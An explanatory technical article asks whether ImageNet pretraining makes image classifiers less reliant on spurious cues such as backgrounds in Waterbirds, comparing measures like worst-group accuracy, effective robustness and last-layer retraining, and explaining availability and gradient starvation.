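# Does ImageNet pretraining protect image classifiers from spurious correlations?

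## The question and the terms needed to follow it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels on a set of example pictures. The network can therefore learn to use anything in a picture that predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens appearing in scans from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Such a network can be accurate on scans from the hospitals it learned from but unreliable on scans from elsewhere.

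The metal token is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, and that may stop predicting it in other data. A core feature is part of what the label means, as the state of the lungs is here. Researchers also use the terms shortcuts, dataset biases and simplicity bias, which Ye and colleagues treat as other names for the same problem or for closely related ones.

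Many image classifiers are first trained to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained further on the task at hand. Researchers disagree about whether this pretraining makes a classifier less dependent on spurious cues, partly because they measure protection differently.

### Waterbirds

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of the photographs in one collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. The label says whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The background shows either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Since they controlled the pasting, they could decide how often bird and background agree, and they put 95%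 of the waterbirds in the training set on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list the resulting counts:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The type of bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious cue. The correlation strength is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, here 4,555 out of 4,795, or 95%. In the remaining 240 images, called counterexamples, the cue and label disagree. Only these images provide evidence during training that the background can mislead. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so only 56 of the counterexamples show a waterbird on land, while the other 184 show a landbird on water.

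Counterexamples are even rarer in some other datasets. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reports that they make up 0.5% of BFFHQ, a set of faces where the label is age and the cue is gender, and 0% of ImageNet-9, where the cue is again the background. When there are no counterexamples, a network can fit the training data perfectly using only the cue.

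To find out what a network has learned, researchers need a shifted test set, in which the cue either no longer predicts the label or predicts the opposite label. In the Waterbirds test set, half of the landbirds appear on water and half of the waterbirds on land. Label and cue together divide the images into the four groups in the table above, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. Papers on Waterbirds most often report this figure because a network can misclassify most of a small group without lowering its average accuracy much.

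### A classifier that reads only the background

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it sees water and "landbird" whenever it sees land. It is right on 95% of new images drawn like the training set, because the background matches the label in 95% of them. If the backgrounds are random, it is right half the time. It is always wrong on landbirds over water and waterbirds over land, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

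Now compare a second imaginary classifier, which looks only at the bird and recognises it correctly nine times out of ten, whatever the background.

| | Images like the training set | Random backgrounds | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Reads only the bird, 90% reliably | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The classifier that relies on backgrounds scores five points higher on ordinary test data, so someone choosing between the two on that basis would pick the one that fails when the backgrounds change.

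The way average accuracy is reported on Waterbirds can hide this failure. The test images have balanced backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares of the training set when they compute the average. A classifier that uses only the background would therefore get an "average accuracy" of 95% on a test set where it misclassifies half the images. A high average computed this way reflects performance under the original correlation and is little evidence of how well the classifier performs without it.

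Real networks fall between the two imaginary ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds for 300 passes through the data. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped after a single pass, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to what the background reader would score. Both runs started from ImageNet weights, so those weights do not prevent a network from relying on the background. They might still reduce that reliance, but we can't tell from these runs because they include no network that started without ImageNet.

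The second common dataset is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender. The cue is informative mainly in one direction. In the training set, 94% of the blond faces are women's, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. The faces without blond hair are split almost evenly between women and men.

### Two starting points for the same network

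"ImageNet" means ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, unless a study specifies a larger version. ImageNet pretraining means training a network to tell those classes apart, then using the resulting weights as the starting point for another task. The network's last layer produces one score for each of the 1,000 classes, so for a task with different classes, such as telling two kinds of bird apart, practitioners replace that layer with one of the right size and continue training on the new task. This is called fine-tuning. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, from linear probing, which updates only the last one. "Fine-tuning" without a qualifier means full fine-tuning. Training from scratch means training on the target task starting from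 random weights.

One way to answer the question would be to train two copies of the same network on a target dataset with a known spurious cue, one starting from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights. Both would then be tested on images where the cue no longer predicts the label. If the pretrained copy depends less on the cue, pretraining has protected it.

Few papers compare pretrained networks with the same networks trained from scratch. Izmailov and colleagues note that almost all work on Waterbirds and CelebA uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. One reason the comparison is rare is the computation it requires. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch on several datasets and finds more shortcut learning in those trained from scratch. It leaves one of its architectures, ConvNeXt-T,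 out of the comparison because training it from scratch would have taken too much computation.

Even a clean comparison can be hard to generalise from. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes one that used pictures of dogs and cats and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The network without pretraining depended on the shortcut, while the pretrained one depended more on the true label. But as the paper points out, ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had learned the core feature before training on the target task. The result could differ for a task whose classes are absent from ImageNet.

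A network trained from random weights on fewer than 5,000 images may be bad at recognising birds on any background. The pretrained copy can then have higher worst-group accuracy because it recognises birds better in general, even if it relies on the background just as much.

### The network designs

The studies use different networks, but five designs come up repeatedly. Three are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image to look for the same pattern at every position.

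*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, which stacks many such layers and adds each block's input to its output. These additions are called "shortcut connections", but they are unrelated to shortcut learning.

*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, in which every layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block, placed side by side instead of added together.

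ConvNeXt is a purely convolutional network that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They started from a ResNet and modernised it by borrowing design choices from transformers one at a time. ConvNeXt first cuts the image into patches of 4×4 pixels and then applies filters that cover 7×7 positions, larger than ResNet's usual 3×3.

Swin is a transformer, a type of network that relies on attention. In attention, each patch of the image gathers information from other patches, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that applies attention only within small windows. The windows shift from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders, and neighbouring patches merge as the image moves through the network.

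A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is built from fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and has no sliding filters or attention. In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) adapt this design to images by alternating layers that combine information within a patch with layers that combine it across patches. They acknowledge that their network can be seen as a very special kind of convolutional network, though typical convolutional networks are not special cases of it.

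Swin is a transformer and an MLP is not convolutional, so both serve as contrasts to the first three designs. If pretraining changed the use of spurious cues in those three but not in Swin or the MLP, convolution would be a plausible explanation. Training recipes could also explain the difference, because they often vary between designs. In the ConvNeXt experiments, a transformer-style recipe alone raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%.

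### Why researchers expected protection

The expectation that pretraining would help came partly from work on distribution shift, a change between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Models trained from scratch tend to lose accuracy in a predictable way under a given shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount that earlier studies had found some pretrained models that broke this pattern, doing much better on the changed data than from-scratch models with the same accuracy on the original data. Pretraining gave large gains on some shifts and none on others, but these results made it look like a plausible route to robustness.

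*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) made the broadest claim. It responded to a 2018 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues, which argued that ImageNet pretraining mostly saves time, because on several tasks networks trained from scratch matched the accuracy of pretrained ones if they trained for long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for ordinary accuracy and looked for other benefits. They pretrained networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels and fine-tuned them mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes.

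They ran five kinds of test:

- Adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image that someone has chosen to fool the network. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% to 57.4%. This required adversarial pretraining, in which the network faces such attacks while it is still learning ImageNet; ordinary pretraining gave no substantial robustness.
- Label corruption, in which some training labels are randomly wrong. A summary measure of error on CIFAR-10 fell from 28.7% to 15.9%.
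- Class imbalance, in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. In the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, error on the rarer classes fell from 26.0% to 8.8%.
- Out-of-distribution detection, meaning the ability to flag images unlike anything in training. The standard score for this rose from 69.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100.
- Calibration, or how well a network's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. The error fell from 13.3% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100.

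The gains did not depend on the network having seen the target classes during pretraining. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and pretrained again, adversarial accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, and pretraining still helped when training labels were corrupted. The dog-and-cat comparison does not include a check of this kind.

None of the five tests covered spurious cues. The closest two, class imbalance and label corruption, both differ from the Waterbirds problem. A rare class gives the network few examples to learn from, but nothing in those examples suggests a wrong answer, whereas the forest behind a waterbird does. Corrupted labels do train the network towards wrong answers, but Hendrycks and colleagues assigned them at random, so no visible feature of the image predicts the error. In Waterbirds the labels are correct, and the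 background predicts them 95% of the time. A network could therefore resist random label noise very well and still learn to classify by background.

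## Three measures of protection and why they disagree

Whether a pretrained network counts as protected depends on what a study measures. Researchers can check how accurate the network is once the spurious cue no longer predicts the label, how far that accuracy exceeds what a good network trained from scratch would achieve, or whether the layers below the last one have learned the core feature. These measures can give different results for the same pair of networks.

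### Accuracy on the shifted test set

The most direct measure is accuracy on the shifted test set, either averaged over all images or for the worst group alone. If a pretrained network scores higher there than the same network trained from scratch, pretraining has helped, though perhaps only by improving recognition in general.

Published worst-group accuracies vary a lot between studies, even for a single network design. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned from ImageNet weights reached 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' study, 68.9% in Izmailov and colleagues' study, and 74.9% in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The 15-point spread probably comes from training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A gap between a pretrained network in one paper and a from-scratch network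 in another therefore means little, so both networks need to come from the same study.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is meant to separate lower reliance on the cue from better recognition in general. It is a network's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy expected of a from-scratch network with the same ordinary accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it as their main measure.

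The expected value comes from a regularity that researchers call "accuracy on the line". When they train many networks from scratch on the same data and plot shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line, even when the networks differ in architecture, settings and training method.

The line is straight only after each accuracy is converted with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. This function turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33. On this scale, the step from 90% to 99% is more than twice as long as the step from 80% to 90%. This makes sense because the first step removes nine tenths of the errors, while the second removes half.

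If A is ordinary accuracy and S is shifted accuracy, the line is

Φ⁻¹(S) = a · Φ⁻¹(A) + b

Researchers estimate the slope a and the intercept b from from-scratch networks only. For a pretrained network with ordinary accuracy A* and shifted accuracy S*,

effective robustness = S* − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(A*) + b)

The outer Φ turns the prediction back into a normal accuracy, so the result is in percentage points.

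Fitting the line takes many networks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet for one set of comparisons. For another, they tested a single network at different stages of its training, because training many would have required too much computation.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that networks trained from scratch on some task lie on a line through 80% ordinary and 50% shifted accuracy. The line predicts 65% shifted accuracy at 90% ordinary accuracy, so its slope is 0.88 and its intercept is −0.74. Two pretrained networks, A and B, started from different pretrained weights.

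| Invented network | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the from-scratch line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Pretrained A | 90% | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| Pretrained B | 82% | 60% | 53% | 7 points |

Network A gained 15 points on the shifted test set, but its effective robustness is zero because a from-scratch network with the same 90% ordinary accuracy would be expected to do as well. Network B gained only 10 points, but 7 of them are beyond what its ordinary accuracy explains. Two papers could therefore both be correct if one reported that network A's pretrained weights raised shifted accuracy by 15 points and the other reported that they added no robustness.

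Network A is the better choice for practical use because it is right more often on both kinds of image. Effective robustness is a poor guide to that choice. It is better suited to judging whether pretraining changes what a network relies on, because a higher score on the shifted test set is weak evidence of such a change when ordinary accuracy has risen too. Network B would be better evidence of that change than A.

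Zero effective robustness is also no reason to skip pretraining. On a dataset as small as Waterbirds, a network trained from scratch may be unable to reach the ordinary accuracy of a pretrained one. If so, pretraining is the only practical way to get the extra 15 points. The line would also have no data points in the pretrained networks' accuracy range, so researchers would have to extrapolate it beyond the networks they fitted it to.

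Another problem with this measure is that the line may not be straight on the standard benchmarks. Izmailov and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against ordinary accuracy for 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, most of them pretrained, and found that the relationship was not entirely linear on either dataset. On Waterbirds, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, largely regardless of their ordinary accuracy. On CelebA, the best networks showed the same pattern, with worst-group accuracies between 40% and 50%.

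The best-fitting line on Waterbirds was also very steep, with worst-group accuracy rising 8.3 points for each point of ordinary accuracy. An error of half a point in ordinary accuracy would therefore move the expected worst-group accuracy by about four points. Effective robustness based on worst-group accuracy would be unreliable under these conditions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider only shifts where the linear fit is strong.

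### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced a different kind of test, which they call deep feature reweighting. Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn the image into a list of numbers, called features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. A network could therefore have good features for the bird and still classify by background, if its last layer gives the background features too much weight. Last-layer retraining checks for this by keeping the features and replacing the last layer:

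1. Train the network on the biased training set in the usual way, without correcting for the cue.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the layers below it.
3. Assemble a small set of images in which all groups are equally large, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. On the usual benchmarks these images come from the validation set, which is data held back from training. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
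4. Pass these images through the frozen layers and fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that predicts the label from the features.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the resulting weights to get the new last layer.
6. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so every fit uses 532 images. That is far fewer than the number of features, so many different weightings would fit the images perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add an ℓ1 penalty, which discourages large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. They choose the penalty's strength using half of the validation set, then refit on all of it.

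The effect on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was large:

| | Worst group, as trained | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average, as trained | Average, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Both cases use the same features, so those features already contained the information needed to classify the worst group. The averages, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four points, probably because the new last layer relies less on a cue that helps on the common groups.

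Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the features of ImageNet-pretrained networks fine-tuned on versions of Waterbirds with correlation strengths of 50%, 95% and 100%. On normal test images, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same networks scored 94.7%, 93.7% and 94%. Even the network trained at 100% correlation, which had seen no counterexamples, could recognise the birds without the backgrounds.

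These networks all started from ImageNet weights, so their bird features may have come from ImageNet. But networks trained from scratch can also learn core features from biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious cue, and the bottom half showed the core feature. With a correlation strength of 100%, the network relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer still recovered the core feature well when the bottom half showed a handwritten 7 or 9, or a coat or a dress. It worked less well when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which are harder to recognise. At correlation strengths of 99% and 95%, retraining the last layer recovered the core feature in all three versions, with accuracy close to the best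 achievable.

A high score after last-layer retraining is evidence that pretraining helps only if a network trained from scratch scores lower after the same retraining.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and on a set of skin images in which the spurious cue is a patch. Worst-group accuracy improved again, but the retrained classifier still relied on some spurious correlations.

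### Good features in a classifier that still fails

Networks with very different worst-group accuracy can have equally good features. Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.9% with ordinary training and 90.7% with group DRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1% and 89.9%, so group DRO's 22-point advantage disappeared. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by producing a better last layer and does little to improve the features.

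A network can score lowest on one of these two measures and highest on the other. Weight decay is a common setting that keeps a network's weights small during training. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a network without it on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was the lowest of all the settings they tried, about five points below the best. After last-layer retraining, the same network was the best.

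A network can also learn good core features and still encode the spurious cue. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to predict the background instead of the bird, and in one such test on Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%. That network's features encoded the background about as clearly as similar networks encode the bird.

Accuracy after last-layer retraining is thus useful to someone who has a balanced set of images and plans to refit the last layer. For someone who will use the network as trained, the relevant measure is its shifted accuracy without retraining. Retraining can also help show where a failure arises. If worst-group accuracy is low before retraining and high afterwards, the network had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight. If it stays low, the features are probably inadequate.

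### ImageNet weights compared with random weights

In their 2022 paper, Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to compare starting weights. They trained a ResNet-50 from five starting points on each of four datasets. One starting point was random weights, and the other four came from training on ImageNet, one with its labels and three without. Those three used DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which train the network to produce matching outputs for altered copies of the same picture.

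Two of the datasets are Waterbirds and CelebA. The third consists of satellite images, which the network sorts into 62 types of building or land use. Its groups are regions of the world, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region. The fourth consists of chest X-rays labelled by whether the patient has a collapsed lung. The spurious cue is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it appears mostly in patients who have already been diagnosed. The score is AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. Guessing would score 50%.

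All of the scores below are for the worst group after last-layer retraining:

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite images | Chest X-rays (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 86% | 28% | 69% |
| ImageNet with labels | 94% | 88% | 44% | 73% |
| DINO | 89% | 89% | 40% | 74% |
| SimCLR | 85% | 89% | 41% | 72% |
| Barlow Twins | 88% | 87% | 45% | 68% |

Standard ImageNet pretraining raised the score by 38 points on Waterbirds but by only 2 on CelebA. A likely reason is that CelebA has about 34 times as many training images, so a network that starts from random weights has far more opportunity to learn what blond hair looks like. Hair colour may also be easier to learn than the difference between types of bird.

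Networks pretrained on ImageNet's pictures without the labels still scored between 85% and 89% on Waterbirds, at least 29 points above the network that started from random weights.

The other two datasets provide less evidence about spurious cues. The satellite images are difficult because some regions have few training images and the test images are from later years than the training images. The aim was never to make the network ignore the region. Izmailov and colleagues could not balance the groups in the X-ray dataset because, as far as they know, it contains no healthy patients with a chest drain, so they fitted the last layer on all of the validation images instead. The gains of 16 and 4 points on these datasets could come mostly from better recognition in general.

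Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper gives four different figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Each time, a ResNet-50 starts from standard ImageNet weights, trains on Waterbirds and then gets a new last layer. The figure is 94% in the comparison of starting weights, 92.9% in a test of how much training on Waterbirds adds, 91.1% in the comparison with group DRO and 89% in a comparison of ways to vary the training images. The stated settings are the same in all four, and the paper does not explain the differences. Only the 91.1% figure comes with a measure of spread, a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs.

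A five-point discrepancy hardly matters next to a gap of 38 points, but the gap on CelebA is only 2 points. The pretrained network scored 88% there in the comparison of starting weights and 89.4% in the comparison with group DRO, so the advantage of pretraining is barely larger than the 1.4-point difference between two figures for the same network.

More importantly, the scores in the table measure the features, not how the classifiers behaved as trained. A network that scored 94% may have relied heavily on the background until its last layer was retrained. For a randomly initialised network, Izmailov and colleagues list accuracy both as trained and after last-layer retraining only in a text task, where the language model BERT judges how two sentences relate to each other. Pretraining on text raised worst-group accuracy there by 40 points as trained (from 26.0% to 66.1%) and by 28 points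 after last-layer retraining (from 45.4% to 73.8%). Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 59.1% to 82.3%, so even the 40-point gain doesn't show that the pretrained model relied less on the cue.

### What the network knew before it saw Waterbirds

To find out how much of a network's ability to recognize birds comes from ImageNet, Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet weights and fitted only a new last layer, using balanced images from the Waterbirds validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. When they first fine-tuned the network on the Waterbirds training set, it was 92.9%. Fine-tuning therefore added 4.7 points, which is no more than the unexplained variation between the paper's figures.

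The untrained features were also far better than those of the ResNet-50 trained only on Waterbirds, which scored 56%. Training on Waterbirds barely changed the score of a larger network, a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which went from 94% to 94.3%. ImageNet-22k is a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the bird types in Waterbirds.

For this reason Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. A new training method that starts from ImageNet weights and teaches the network nothing would still reach about 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining. The other three datasets are more informative, because training on the target data improved the features of every network tested. CelebA still has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the best network without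 any training on it reached 88.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best network with training.

The warning applies to comparisons between training methods. The same experiment is still direct evidence that ImageNet weights can supply the core feature before training on the target task begins. The fine-tuned classifier can still fail, and its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%. Training a new last layer raised that to 91.1%, so much of the failure came from how the original last layer weighted the features after training on biased data.

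### How the last layer is fitted

Last-layer retraining measures the features by fitting a classifier to them, so the result depends on how the classifier is fitted. A retrained last layer is an example of a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to a network's features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, September 2026) examined one choice in how to fit such a probe.

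Researchers usually fit these classifiers with a penalty on large weights, and the penalty has a side effect. Some combinations of features vary a lot from image to image and others vary little. A classifier can use a combination that varies a lot with only a small weight, which costs little. To get the same influence from a combination that varies little, it needs a large weight and pays a large penalty. With an ℓ2 penalty, which charges for the square of each weight, the total charge is

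τ · (v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty, λ₁ is the variance of the first combination, and v₁ is how strongly the classifier's output depends on that combination. In a hypothetical case where the background has 25 times the variance of the bird in the features, the penalty for relying on the background is one twenty-fifth of the penalty for relying equally on the bird. The penalty therefore favors the background regardless of how well it predicts the label.

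Whitening removes this preference. It rescales the features before the fit so that they are uncorrelated and all combinations of them have the same variance, without using any information about the cue. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s and fitted linear probes to the biased training data. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unscaled features and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which gives each feature the same variance but leaves the features correlated. The features came from the same networks each time, and only the scaling differed.

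Whitening works only to the extent that the cue lies in high-variance combinations of features. The cue may lie elsewhere, and whitening made no significant difference on a text task where negation words were the cue.

On Waterbirds, whitening also improved last-layer retraining, which uses balanced data, but it had no significant effect on CelebA. The Waterbirds result may not apply to Kirichenko and Izmailov's figures. Holstege and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds whose validation set has the same bias as the training set and only 13 images in its smallest group, so each balanced fit used 52 images instead of 532. They also used an ℓ2 penalty, whereas the original method uses ℓ1.

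The scaling problem could still affect comparisons between starting weights. Pretraining might make the bird features vary more strongly without adding any information about birds, and a penalised fit would then give the pretrained network a higher score. Izmailov and colleagues fitted the last layer the same way for every starting point, which makes the comparison consistent but does not rule out this effect. Scaling is unlikely to explain the whole 38-point gap on Waterbirds, which is larger than any effect of scaling that Holstege and colleagues report. A two-point gap, like the one on CelebA, could easily come from the fit.

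## How starting weights can change which cue is learned

The effect of scaling on linear probes is one case of a more general problem. Even when two features predict the label equally well, a network may rely mostly on one because it is easier to extract from the image. If ImageNet weights make the core feature easier to extract, they could change which feature the network relies on, even with the same training data.

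### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. In the Waterbirds training set, the background has a predictivity of 95%, while the bird's is 100% because the label is the type of bird. If predictivity alone determined what networks learn, they would all classify by the bird.

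To vary the two properties independently, Hermann and colleagues built artificial data. Each example has a label and two numbers, z_s for the spurious cue and z_c for the core feature. The sign of each number points to one of the two labels, and the feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which it points to the right one. The core feature is right 90% of the time and the cue between 50% and 90%. The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers:

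x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions that spread each feature across the list, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears. Raising α_s makes the cue stand out more without making it more accurate, so the ratio α_s/α_c measures the cue's relative availability.

Both features carry information about the label, so even an ideal classifier would use the cue to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with a statistically optimal classifier. They test the network on 900 combinations of the two features, spread evenly over a grid, and record how closely its answers follow each feature. The difference gives a score from −1 (only the core feature matters) to +1 (only the cue matters). Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

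Hermann and colleagues first tested MLPs. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, the networks relied more on the more available cue even if it was less predictive than the core feature. In one test, the cue was right 85% of the time but appeared 64 times as strongly as the core feature, and the bias grew as the researchers added layers. Purely linear networks were relatively unbiased, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. Image classifiers such as ResNet have many nonlinear layers.

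Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger α · Φ⁻¹(ρ), where α is the feature's availability, ρ is its predictivity, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function used for effective robustness. Φ⁻¹(ρ) is 1.28 for a core feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for a cue that is right 85% of the time, so the cue would have more influence if its availability were more than about 24% higher. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

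Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square at random positions in each image, with the circle's colour encoding the cue and the square's colour encoding the other feature. They trained ResNet-18 on these images from random weights and varied the size of the circle. When both shapes were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with its size. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the square was more predictive.

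Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks rely on them. In further tests on Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. Each change made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch more accurate on images where the background didn't match the bird.

### Why learning one feature slows the other

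Availability affects which feature a network learns first, which in turn affects how much it learns about the other. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, corrects the network on each image in proportion to the probability it still gives the wrong label. Suppose two labels are equally common, the bird always indicates the right one, and the background does so in 95% of training images.

1. At the start, the network gives each label a probability of 50%. Every image produces a correction of 0.5, and every correction strengthens the use of the bird.
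2. The background is easier to extract, so the network learns it first. If it knows only the background, the best it can do is give 95% probability to the label that usually goes with that background.
3. On the images where bird and background agree, the correction falls from 0.5 to 0.05.
4. On the counterexamples, the correction rises from 0.5 to 0.95.
5. The average correction that still strengthens the use of the bird is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 19% of what it was at the start.

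For a correlation strength of λ, the same calculation gives a factor of 4λ(1 − λ). Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive this factor in *Complexity Matters* for a network in which one part has fully learned the cue and the rest has learned almost nothing. The factor is 4% when λ is 99%, and zero when there are no counterexamples. The counterexamples supply half of the remaining signal, however few they are.

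Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. (The gradient is the direction and size of the correction to the weights.) Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved for a simplified network that strengthening one feature can reduce the network's final response to another. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to separate two groups of points on a plane, and it used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Training for longer, changing the architecture and applying several standard methods against overfitting did not make the network use both again.

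Qiu and colleagues measured how long the delay lasts, using lists of +1s and −1s as inputs. In a typical experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries, and the cue, which a network can learn much faster, was the product of four others. The network took longer to learn the core feature when the cue was simpler or the correlation was stronger, and even a cue almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. But with an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a correlation strength of 99%.

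With a limited dataset, slower learning of the core feature led to worse final performance. This is the more realistic case, since Waterbirds has only 240 counterexamples. A network can memorise that few images, and once it has, they no longer produce corrections that would teach it about birds in general.

This account is simplified, because networks do not always learn the cue before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that a network learned both at once with a different kind of function, in which easy parts help the network learn harder ones. They also found that networks kept a strongly correlated cue in their features after learning the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues found something similar on Waterbirds, where a new last layer could still predict the background from the features.

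### How ImageNet weights could reverse the order

The same arithmetic applies if the network learns to recognise the bird first. Suppose it already gives the correct label a probability of 90% on every image, so each correction is 0.1. Using the background would reduce the error on 95% of the images and increase it on the other 5%, so the net signal for learning the background would be 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.09. In an untrained network, it would be 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. Learning the bird first would cut the initial signal for learning the background by four fifths.

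A pretrained network starts fine-tuning with less confidence than that, because its last layer is new. But if the layers below already separate waterbirds from landbirds, the new layer can quickly learn to use that information. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy without fine-tuning, which suggests that ImageNet weights provide such features.

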